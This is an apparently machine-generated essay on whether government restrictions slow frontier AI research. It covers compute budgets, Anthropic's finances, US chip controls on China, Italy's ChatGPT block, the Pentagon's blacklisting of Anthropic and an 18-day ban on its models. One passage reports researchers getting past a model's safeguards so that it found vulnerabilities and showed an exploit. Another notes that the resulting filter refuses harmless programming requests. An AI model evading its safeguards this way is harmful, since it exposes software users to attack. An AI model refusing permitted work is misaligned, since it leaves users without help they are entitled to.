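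Gan's model can't show whether losing customers would slow the growth of compute, because it assumes that total compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of sales, which he lists as a limitation. He argues that a developer with unused compute would eventually build less, but only after the period he studies. His argument is plausible for an 18-month takeoff, since companies order compute so far ahead, but much less plausible if AGI is five or ten years away.

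### A two-year example

Suppose a developer has already paid $1 million each for this year's 100 units of compute, and it uses 70 for research and 30 for customers. Next year it plans to have 200 units, with 140 for research and 60 for customers. Each unit that serves customers brings in $5 million a year.

The government then bans some uses of AI, and a third of the demand disappears. This frees 10 units this year and 20 next year, all of which go to research. But the developer also loses $50 million in sales this year. It can cover the loss from savings or by selling shares, or it can buy less compute for next year. If it cuts its compute budget by the full $50 million, it buys 50 fewer units.

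| Share of the lost sales taken from compute purchases | Research this year | Research next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 70 | 140 | 210 |
| 0% | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| 40% | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| 60% | 80 | 130 | 210 |
| 100% | 80 | 110 | 190 |

Research always gains in the first year. Let L₁ and L₂ be the compute that lost customers free in the first and second years, and let b be the compute that the developer no longer buys. Research has less compute in the second year if

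b > L₂

and less over the two years together if

b > L₁ + L₂

Lost sales slow research when they reduce compute purchases by more than the compute they free. In this example, research loses overall only if the developer cuts its compute budget by more than 60% of the lost sales. If research has diminishing returns, with an elasticity of 1/2, the break-even point is about 67%, because extra compute is worth more in the first year, when compute is scarcer. If sales and compute keep doubling for many years, the break-even point for total research compute falls towards 40%, because the developer gets the first year's extra compute only once.

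The same calculation shows how much the higher margins matter. Let v be the sales that a dollar of customers' compute brings in, and let g be L₂/L₁, the growth in the compute that the ban frees. Research loses compute over the two years if the share of lost sales taken from the compute budget exceeds

(1 + g)/v

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's v was about 6.8. If g is 2, as in the example, the break-even share is about 44%, or 54% after subtracting partner fees and marketing from sales. In the first half of 2025, v was only about 1.1, so Anthropic would have had to cut its compute purchases by about $2.60 for each dollar of lost sales before research lost anything. The critics' prediction was therefore much more likely to be right in 2025 than it is now.

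### Would lost sales reduce compute purchases?

Losing customers probably wouldn't slow an AI company's research much for the first year or two. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and it can't easily cancel the next few years' worth. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. If customers disappeared next month, most of the chips would still arrive and Anthropic would still have to pay for them, so it would lose nothing by giving them to researchers.

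Anthropic also has enough money to pay for about seven years of compute without any customers, if it keeps spending on compute at the rate of the first half of 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments.

Anthropic's compute bill is about to become much larger, though. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five deals with the biggest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. The same reserves would then last about 15 months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's yearly revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to justify its spending commitments. A rule that prevented this growth could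 force Anthropic to sell capacity, renegotiate contracts or stop expanding.

Investors could react before AI companies lost any customers, because they pay for expected sales. Anthropic hoped to raise about $100 billion by selling shares, and people familiar with the plans expected a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, it would have to sell 5% of the company, or 10% if bad news about regulation halved the valuation. The owners would be much worse off, but the company could still buy the same chips. Research would suffer if investors wouldn't pay a price the owners would accept, or if the owners decided not to give up such a large stake. Spending on compute could then fall by more than the lost sales.

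Developers have reasons to protect research even when money is short. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive use and revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. A company that believes this would probably cut marketing or free access before research. But if rules closed most of the market for better models, developing one would earn less.

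A one-time loss of sales matters less when revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion. If a rule took away a tenth of its sales, growth at that rate would make up the loss in less than a month. The company would still earn less than it would have without the rule, but the effect would be about the same as delaying its growth by a month. A rule that slowed sales growth would be more serious, for the same reason that slower compute growth causes longer delays than a one-time loss of compute. Permanently banning AI from medicine, for example, might barely affect this year's revenue but take away much of the revenue that investors expect in the 2030s.

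We can't infer much about other AI companies from Anthropic's position. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's losses deepened, so OpenAI's research could suffer sooner if investors lost confidence. Google and Meta can pay for research with their advertising revenue, so losing AI customers would restrict them less.

Only a broad restriction would reduce sales enough to slow frontier research. Colorado's law is far too narrow to do that, at least by itself. The largest threat would be a rule that stopped businesses from using AI to write software, since Anthropic earns so much of its money from that use.

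### Small firms and leaders

Compliance costs can hurt small companies badly while barely affecting the frontier developers. Suppose a rule requires every company to do $200,000 of legal and technical work. That is 10% of annual revenue for a start-up with $2 million in sales. For Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, it is roughly 0.0004%.

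AI companies could lose customers under Colorado's new law because it no longer exempts small businesses. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). The law also voids any contract in which one company promises to cover a second company's liability for discrimination by the second, so a small employer that buys a hiring tool can't pass this risk on to the vendor.

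Other parts of the law should limit the damage. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court, if a fix is possible. His department has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, though Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), similar rules take effect in California on the same day but apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which may leave out many automated systems. Unlike Colorado's law, the laws on frontier developers place most duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue.

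If small firms fail, as many app developers seem to have done under the GDPR, the effect on frontier research depends on what their customers use instead. A start-up that builds hiring software on Claude is a customer of Anthropic. If it closes and employers go back to reading applications themselves, Anthropic loses sales and frontier research loses funding. But if the employers switch to a larger vendor whose software also runs on Claude, Anthropic earns about as much as before.

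A small firm that trains its own models is a competitor, so its failure could help the leaders. The leaders might then feel less pressure to improve, but probably not much less, because the strongest competitors of a company like Anthropic are other large companies, such as OpenAI and Google, which can also afford lawyers. Losing small developers would matter more if one of them had a promising method that the large companies were ignoring and its researchers couldn't pursue it anywhere else.

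## What happened when governments restricted AI companies?

Governments have cut AI companies off from chips, customers, building sites and, in one case, a newly released model. Most of these restrictions cost the companies money but had no visible effect on their research. The exception is American limits on chip sales to China, which clearly made research harder for Chinese developers, though they were already behind the frontier.

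### American chip controls on China

Most rules on AI companies are meant to protect somebody, and any harm to the industry is a side effect. The chip controls were meant to hold an industry back. They have changed many times since the United States introduced them:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans sales of the best AI chips to China, along with equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia designs slower versions, including the H800, which it can still sell. |
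| October 2023 | The US bans the slower versions too. Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20. |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales. |
| August 2025 | The US agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The US opens the way for sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, with a case-by-case review. |
| May 2026 | Chinese buyers have approval for nearly 880,000 chips but have received none of them. |

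The early controls had large gaps. Chinese companies could buy the H800 chip legally for about seven months in 2023, and they stockpiled chips before each new ban. Smugglers brought in more through Singapore and Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, because the controls mainly restrict where chips are shipped, not who uses them remotely. Chinese models from 2023 and 2024 are therefore weak evidence of what a strict ban would do.

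American companies also lost money. When the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter for stock and orders it no longer needed. Its total revenue still grew, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make.

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten relays projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026:

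| Scenario | US additions for each unit China adds |
|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10 |
| The US allows sales of advanced chips | about 2 |

Smuggling would thus roughly triple the compute China adds. In the last row, legal sales lower the ratio both by adding to China's compute and by reducing America's, since, as Alexander points out, a chip that China buys is one that an American company can't use. Suppose the two countries share 11 units of new compute, ten for the United States and one for China. For the ratio to fall to 2, China would need about 3.7 units, leaving 7.3 for the United States. China would then add 3.7 times as much as before, not five times, and the United States would add 27% less.

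This means the controls may have slightly sped up progress at the frontier. If American developers permanently had 27% less compute, and their compute kept doubling every six months, they would be 2.7 months behind where they would otherwise have been. This is an upper estimate because it assumes chip factories are working at full capacity and every chip sold to China would otherwise go to an American AI developer.

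The United States has now adopted a version of the policy that Alexander warned about, but no chips had shipped under it by May 2026, so it hadn't changed the balance. This is partly because the Chinese government has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips, hoping that they will buy Chinese ones. Both governments have therefore contributed to the chip shortage among China's AI developers, which makes it harder to say how much of the shortage the American rules caused.

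#### What the shortage did to Chinese research

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In its technical report on the V3.2 model in late 2025, DeepSeek said that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because the company had used less compute to train it, and that it planned to fix this by using more.

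DeepSeek might exaggerate the shortage to make its results look more impressive. But in the second statement it admits a weakness in its own product, and we would expect that weakness if compute matters as much as forecasters think. The statement is also about as direct as evidence for step 2 of the harm argument can be, because a government took away an input and the developer described what its model lacked as a result.

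The delay is harder to measure. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap in capability is therefore smaller than expected from the gap in compute.

One reason is that Chinese developers are following American ones, which is easier than leading. They can read American papers, train their models on American models' answers, and avoid approaches that have already failed for others. Alexander thinks most advances by one country quickly reach the other, some through theft. National compute totals also exaggerate the difference between individual developers, because several American companies share their country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. A Chinese company that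 concentrated its chips on one training run could do better than the tenfold ratio implies.

Some of the seven-month lag would exist without any controls. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no Chinese company had anything as good, and the first controls were less than two months old. The controls can't have delayed Chinese developers by more than seven months unless they would otherwise have overtaken the Americans. So by the start of 2026, the controls had probably delayed them by between zero and seven months. The delay could grow if Chinese factories still can't make comparable chips once the stockpiles are obsolete. Alexander expects China to take a decade or more to catch up in chipmaking.

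### Did the shortage make Chinese developers more efficient?

Some people think the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with less. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu came close to saying so in a 2025 *New York Times* essay, writing that Chinese technology had become better despite constraints. They repeated a joke Xu heard in China that America should sanction China's men's football team too, so that it would improve. Zvi Mowshowitz asked in reply whether breaking the players' legs would also help, and argued that Chinese companies' ability to compete despite a disadvantage is no reason to remove it.

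Mowshowitz is right that succeeding despite a shortage is different from succeeding because of it, but a shortage could still lead to some useful inventions. To find out whether the shortage made Chinese developers more efficient overall, one would compare how much compute Chinese and American developers needed to reach the same capability at about the same time. Much of the excitement about DeepSeek in early 2025 came instead from comparing its new model with American models that were most of a year older.

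Dario Amodei explained the problem with this comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He estimated that better methods reduce the cost of training a model to a given level about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that matches a nine-month-old model should need only about a third of the compute, even if it is not unusually skilled at saving compute. Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 model roughly fit this trend. He runs an American competitor and supports export controls, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but his objection to the comparison is sound.

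In 2024, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. He hoped to close this gap. A year and a half later, Alexander concluded that Chinese models were no more compute-efficient than American ones, and that most claims to the contrary relied on miscounting chips. If both are right, Chinese developers caught up in efficiency over that period but didn't pull ahead.

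There is better evidence that the controls changed what engineers worked on. The H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the version Nvidia sold elsewhere, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to reduce the time their chips spent waiting for data. An American developer with faster connections between its chips had less need for such software. As with environmental rules and green patents, we don't know what the engineers would have worked on without the controls.

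DeepSeek's designs also helped other developers. Its V3 model has many small specialised parts, or "experts", and saves compute by using only a few of them for each word. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, Vladimir Nesov noted that V3 used eight experts at a time, while most models of this type used one or two, and that Alibaba's later Qwen3 also used eight. DeepSeek published its method, so American developers could use it too. If the shortage did produce this idea, it may have sped up everyone's research a little.

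The controls helped Chinese developers on balance only if the gain in efficiency outweighed the loss of chips. Progress depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, so a developer with a tenth of the compute needs methods ten times as efficient just to stay level, and it would fall behind again if its rivals copied those methods. Nobody has shown an efficiency gain close to that size. Alexander reports that people who make this argument lose interest in it when he asks whether America should make its own developers more efficient by passing safety rules a hundred times stricter than current proposals.

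### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

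*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the hourly output of over 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the block. It measured their output on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Almost nobody had expected the block, so the other Europeans' output is a good guide to what the Italians would have produced without it. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

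Italian developers' output recovered while ChatGPT was still blocked. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant rise in Italians' use of tools to bypass internet restrictions, such as software that makes a user appear to be in another country. They concluded that people found workarounds quickly but lost some time doing so.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), followed more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that the effects varied with experience. Experienced programmers in Italy got less done on routine tasks after they lost ChatGPT, while less experienced ones wrote more and better code for a short time. The 50% drop is therefore a poor summary of how much programmers depended on ChatGPT, and losing it may not have harmed all of the industry's customers.

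These studies are the most careful measurements of any restriction covered here, but they measure programmers' use of an existing model. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its best model at the time, two weeks before the block, and the company lost no chips or researchers. The block could plausibly have slowed OpenAI's research only by occupying staff who had to deal with the regulator. The result would matter more if Italian programmers had been building frontier models, but even then they would have lost only a few days.

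### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to do much more damage to a frontier developer, Anthropic, in a dispute over military use of its Claude models. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

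The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute escalated. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. The government then took three actions between February 27 and March 3:

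- President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.
- Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military.
- The Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The ban on contractors could have slowed Anthropic's research severely. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon and Google, which are both defence contractors. If the government had enforced the ban literally, Anthropic would have had to find other suppliers for a large part of its chips when demand was high. Losing government customers, by comparison, would have reduced its sales somewhat.

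That didn't happen, because the courts intervened. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation and Trump's order to federal agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). In August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had dropped most of its original security case. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and said instead that it couldn't trust the company. Lin noted that even after the ban, the Defense Department kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic, and the government was discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model.

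The Defense Department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company challenged that designation separately in Washington. The appeals court there refused to suspend it in April and upheld it two to one on September 25. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges did not disagree with Lin's decision, but Anthropic's motives for restricting Claude didn't matter under the second law. The department can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the military. Other federal agencies can still use it.

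In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

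#### How much did it cost Anthropic?

The two courts described the harm differently. Lin wrote that the government's actions threatened to cripple Anthropic. The appeals court called the danger from the second designation a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had told the appeals court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

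Anthropic's later financial results tend to support the appeals court's description, at least for the restrictions that survived. Its quarterly revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, judging by its compute costs and second-quarter revenue, and had more than tripled by the third quarter. The main contract that the Defense Department cancelled was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, which is about 0.2% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

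Anthropic's research didn't visibly suffer either. On June 9, about three months after the designation, it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. But work on that model may well have started before the dispute, so the release is weak evidence of how the dispute affected later research.

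This case shows what happened when a leading developer lost one large customer at a time when it had more demand than it could meet. It doesn't show that a frontier developer can withstand a government boycott, because the ban on contractors was in force for about four weeks and suppliers had good reason to wait for the courts before ending contracts with a fast-growing customer. A lasting ban would have shown what happens when a leading developer loses compute.

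### The 18-day ban on Fable 5

The government restricted Anthropic again on June 12, three days after the June release, by ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities, so it turned both models off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

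Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Their prompts made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic said weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocked the method over 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

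We have only Anthropic's account of much of this, but the sequence of events isn't in doubt. Customers lost access to the company's best models for over two weeks but could still use its older ones. Revenue still rose sharply in the quarter that began as the ban ended. A short product ban can be very disruptive without much affecting the year's sales.

The part of the order that applied to employees matters more for research. The critic of Matthew Barnett's forecast doubted that governments would restrict a developer's internal use of its own models, but this order did so for some staff. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. If a company relies on its newest model to help build the next one, denying those researchers access to that model directly slows the work.

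The loss over 18 days would have been small. If half of a developer's researchers were foreign nationals, and losing the newest model made them a fifth less productive, research would slow by a tenth and the company would lose less than two days of work. Even if Anthropic had stopped capability research completely for those 18 days, Gan's formula implies a delay of about six days at the end of his takeoff period, as long as the company kept adding chips and could use them all afterwards.

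Under a permanent order of this kind, however, a developer would have to rebuild its research teams around people who could legally use its best models, or reassign its foreign staff to work that didn't require those models.

The episode also left Anthropic with continuing burdens. The new filter rejects more harmless requests for programming help, which will annoy some customers. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It didn't say how much compute. If the allocation is 1% of what Anthropic uses for capability research, the delay would be under two days by Gan's formula. The early access could matter more if officials eventually insist on finishing their tests before a release, but even that would delay customers before researchers.

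In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. It was probably right, since it believes that no company can yet make a model impossible to trick. But companies could still train models during a halt to deployment, and at first the halt would free chips for research.

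### Limits on data centres

Blocking data centres restricts compute more directly than blocking a chatbot. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones were using about 7% of the country's electricity, and resumed approvals in 2022 under stricter conditions. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four applicants, a small addition to the more than 1,000 megawatts it already had.

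Much of the growth that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the neighbouring state in Malaysia. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021. By 2024, the market-research firm DC Byte counted well over 1,000, including sites that companies had only planned or begun to build. Singapore's pause was only part of the cause, because Johor also had cheaper land and power. American chip controls probably contributed too, since some of the demand came from Chinese companies that wanted to rent chips they couldn't import.

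Ireland restricted new data centres, but the sector kept growing. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether the local network could cope before connecting another data centre, and the national grid operator more or less stopped accepting new ones around Dublin until 2028. Companies with existing connection agreements could still expand. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. The limits might have prevented a much larger increase, or they might only have started to matter once companies had used up their existing agreements.

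Local opposition in the United States has probably affected AI more, because most frontier developers have their largest sites there. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025. These totals don't show how much capacity the country lost, because a project cancelled in Virginia is still counted if the company builds the same data centre in Ohio. A developer loses only the extra time and money it takes to build elsewhere, plus whatever it can't build anywhere.

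None of these figures separates data centres for AI research from those that store photographs or run ordinary websites. A proper estimate would track the projects that frontier developers tried to build and measure how long developers were delayed in reaching each level of computing power. Any effect would also take a year or two to appear, because a project that a government blocks today would usually not have opened before then.

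### Which cases tell us most about the frontier?

The cases that matter most for the frontier are the ones where a government took away something that researchers needed. In order of how strongly they bear on its pace:

| Case | Who lost what | Effect on research | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Chinese developers lost access to the best chips | DeepSeek reports weaker models; perhaps up to seven months' delay | American developers, who gained chips |
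| Ban on Fable 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff and all customers lost its best models for 18 days | Probably a few days at most | None |
| Data-centre limits | Companies lost building sites | Unknown | Nearby places without limits |
| Blacklisting of Anthropic | Anthropic lost military customers | None visible | Other American developers |
| Italy's ChatGPT block | OpenAI lost Italian users for four weeks | None likely | Programmers elsewhere in Europe |

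The chip controls come first because they have lasted for years and restrict the input that forecasters consider most important. But the Chinese lag might understate how much similar controls would delay American developers, because a follower can make up for lost compute by copying and a leader has nobody to copy. The Fable 5 order affected a leader, but it ended too soon to show much. Italy comes last even though it has the best data, because almost all of the harm fell on people using AI.

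Every company in this table has released better models since it was restricted, but that is weak evidence that restrictions don't slow AI. Suppose a developer would have released major models in January and September, and a restriction delays them to March and November. Both models are still better than anything before them, so observers see steady improvement even though the developer is two months late. Measuring the delay requires knowing when the same capability would have arrived without the restriction, which nobody can observe.

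Researchers can estimate what would have happened without a restriction from the earlier trend, as Peltzman did for medicines, but AI's trend has been changing for other reasons. Investment grew enormously during the chip controls and the government's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue might have grown even faster after the blacklisting if the government had left the company alone. In 2026 some developers also chose to pause parts of their own work, so it would be hard to tell how much of any slowdown a government had caused.

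Comparing a restricted company with an unrestricted one is often better, but it can mislead if the second company benefits from the restriction. If the chip controls slowed Chinese developers by four months and sped up American developers by two, because more chips stayed in the United States, the gap between them would widen by six months. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a large effect, even though the best model in the world would arrive two months earlier than without the controls.

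Small delays are also hard to detect. Leading developers release major models every few months, at irregular intervals, and Epoch AI's estimates of the Chinese lag range over ten months, so nobody would notice if a rule delayed one model by three weeks. A delay of several years would be much easier to notice, because capabilities would level off while forecasts made before the restriction kept rising. That hasn't happened at any of the companies here, which is fairly good evidence that these restrictions didn't cause delays that long. But we can't tell from this record whether they delayed the frontier by a few weeks or not at all.

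## If one country slows down, does AGI arrive later or become less likely?

If one country slows its AI developers, AGI will probably arrive later, but the global delay will usually be shorter than that country's because work can move abroad and rivals can keep going. Developers can also make up some of the lost time once a restriction ends. A delay of a few years hardly changes the probability that AGI ever arrives, unless the restriction becomes permanent or something else goes badly wrong in the meantime.

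### Relocation and rivals

Suppose American developers would build AGI first and Chinese developers would build it seven months later. If nothing changes in China, a rule that slows only the Americans can delay AGI by at most seven months, however strict it is. The real limit could be lower if American developers escape the rule, or higher if Chinese developers depend on American research.

A company that wants to escape a country's rules can move its legal headquarters quickly, but a new data centre takes a year or two to build, and many researchers won't want to emigrate. The company might not have to move everything, though. If a rule applies only to training inside the country, it can keep its staff at home and rent chips abroad, much as data centres went to Johor when Singapore stopped approving them.

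Governments can also make a rule reach beyond their borders. The EU regulates anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the developer trained it. An American developer that moved to Canada to avoid a US rule would still want American customers and chips, and the US government could attach conditions to both. Canada might also copy the rule.

Some American rules could slow foreign developers more than domestic ones. For example, requiring American companies to guard their models against theft would cost them some money, but it would make it harder for foreign rivals to save time by stealing those models.

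### When one company holds back

Companies in the same country face a similar problem. In Gan's model of three equal competitors, each puts half of its compute into research because a head start improves its chance of winning the market. A company a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning. Each company also bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

If one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for all three jointly, the other two go from 50% to 35%. They ease off because each now has one serious competitor instead of two, but they still finish only about two months late. The research shares in this table are Gan's, and the delays follow from his arrival formula:

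| Research share after the cut | Rivals' share if one company cuts | Delay if one company cuts | Delay if all three cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 0.5 months | 10 months |
| 5% | 44% | 0.7 months | 15 months |
| 0.06% | 35% | 2 months | 51 months |

Gan found that one company's deepest cut achieves 27% of the reduction in catastrophe risk that a rule covering all three companies would achieve, but only about 4% of the delay. The risk falls by a larger share because the company that holds back no longer adds much danger itself, even though the others finish almost on time.

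The rivals might speed up instead. They do this when one company makes a small cut and the prize for winning is less than three times what each company keeps whether it wins or not. Gan had to assume the size of the prize, so the 35% isn't a prediction about OpenAI or Google.

### A follower with nobody to follow

China and the United States aren't equal competitors, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower's monthly progress is

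own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan sets it at 10.6%. At first, this learning accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. With a gap G and own research at a steady speed a, it catches up after

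(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, this takes 12 months, twice the original lag. After that the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the speed that the leader would have managed with its own resources at the same point.

A permanent halt by the leader would therefore delay the world's most capable AI by much more than the follower's six-month lag. Gan varies how much the follower can do by itself. His equations also give the delay to the end of the takeoff period if the leader stops for good at the start:

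| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Time to catch the halted leader | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12 months | 30 months |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 19 months |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 13 months |
| 71% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 100% | 4.4 months | under 2 months |

Which row is closest to China matters a great deal. Gan got his 13% by fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower would need about a year to catch a halted leader, not by measuring Chinese research.

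ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives figures that suggest China depends less on the United States. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. If the extra seven months built up over three years, Chinese developers without this help would have made 29 months of progress in 36, or about 80% of the American pace. In that case, even a permanent American halt would delay the end of takeoff by only a few months.

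ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would require American companies to test new models for six months before releasing them. The companies could keep building models during that time, so progress at the frontier wouldn't slow, but Chinese developers who learn from the American models would get them six months later. Such a rule might slow China more than the United States.

#### Would China slow down too?

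Thane Ruthenis expected Chinese companies to lose interest in racing if American ones slowed down. A small test came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Several Chinese engineers objected, according to Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026). Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that people still building their careers can't pause the way people who already have resources can.

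These were social media posts, not decisions by companies or the Chinese government. They express a wish to catch up, which is consistent with Ruthenis's view that Chinese companies follow rather than lead. But nothing in them suggests that Chinese developers would stop once they had caught up.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state tabloid Global Times. Donald Trump also opposed slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). If officials in both countries think this way, each country will be reluctant to slow its own developers for long while the other keeps going.

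Amodei proposed tighter chip controls and better protection against copying and theft, which he thinks would slow China enough to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. American developers could then slow down without losing first place. If he is right, this would delay AGI much more than a slowdown in only one country, because the leader and its closest rival would both be slower.

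### Slower companies and faster armies

A government can restrict AI companies while continuing to build AI itself. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argued that government control would probably slow AI overall but favour its most dangerous uses, because governments have strong reasons to compete militarily and weak reasons to care about risks outside their borders or after the next election. His example was nuclear technology, where governments cracked down on civilian use and the nuclear power industry stagnated, yet they raced each other to build weapons.

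The history supports only part of this. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, five years before its first full-scale civilian nuclear power plant opened, and its warhead stockpile peaked in 1967, before most of the rise in reactor costs. Strict rules for power companies therefore didn't cause the arms race. The example does show that a government can make a technology expensive for everyone else without holding back its own use of it.

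Military AI is harder to separate from commercial AI. The Pentagon tried hard to get Claude on its own terms in early 2026, which suggests it had no equivalent of its own. Customers and investors pay the huge cost of frontier models. If regulation drove that money away, a government would have to replace it from taxes to keep the same pace. It might do so in a crisis, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, but otherwise frontier progress would probably slow along with the companies.

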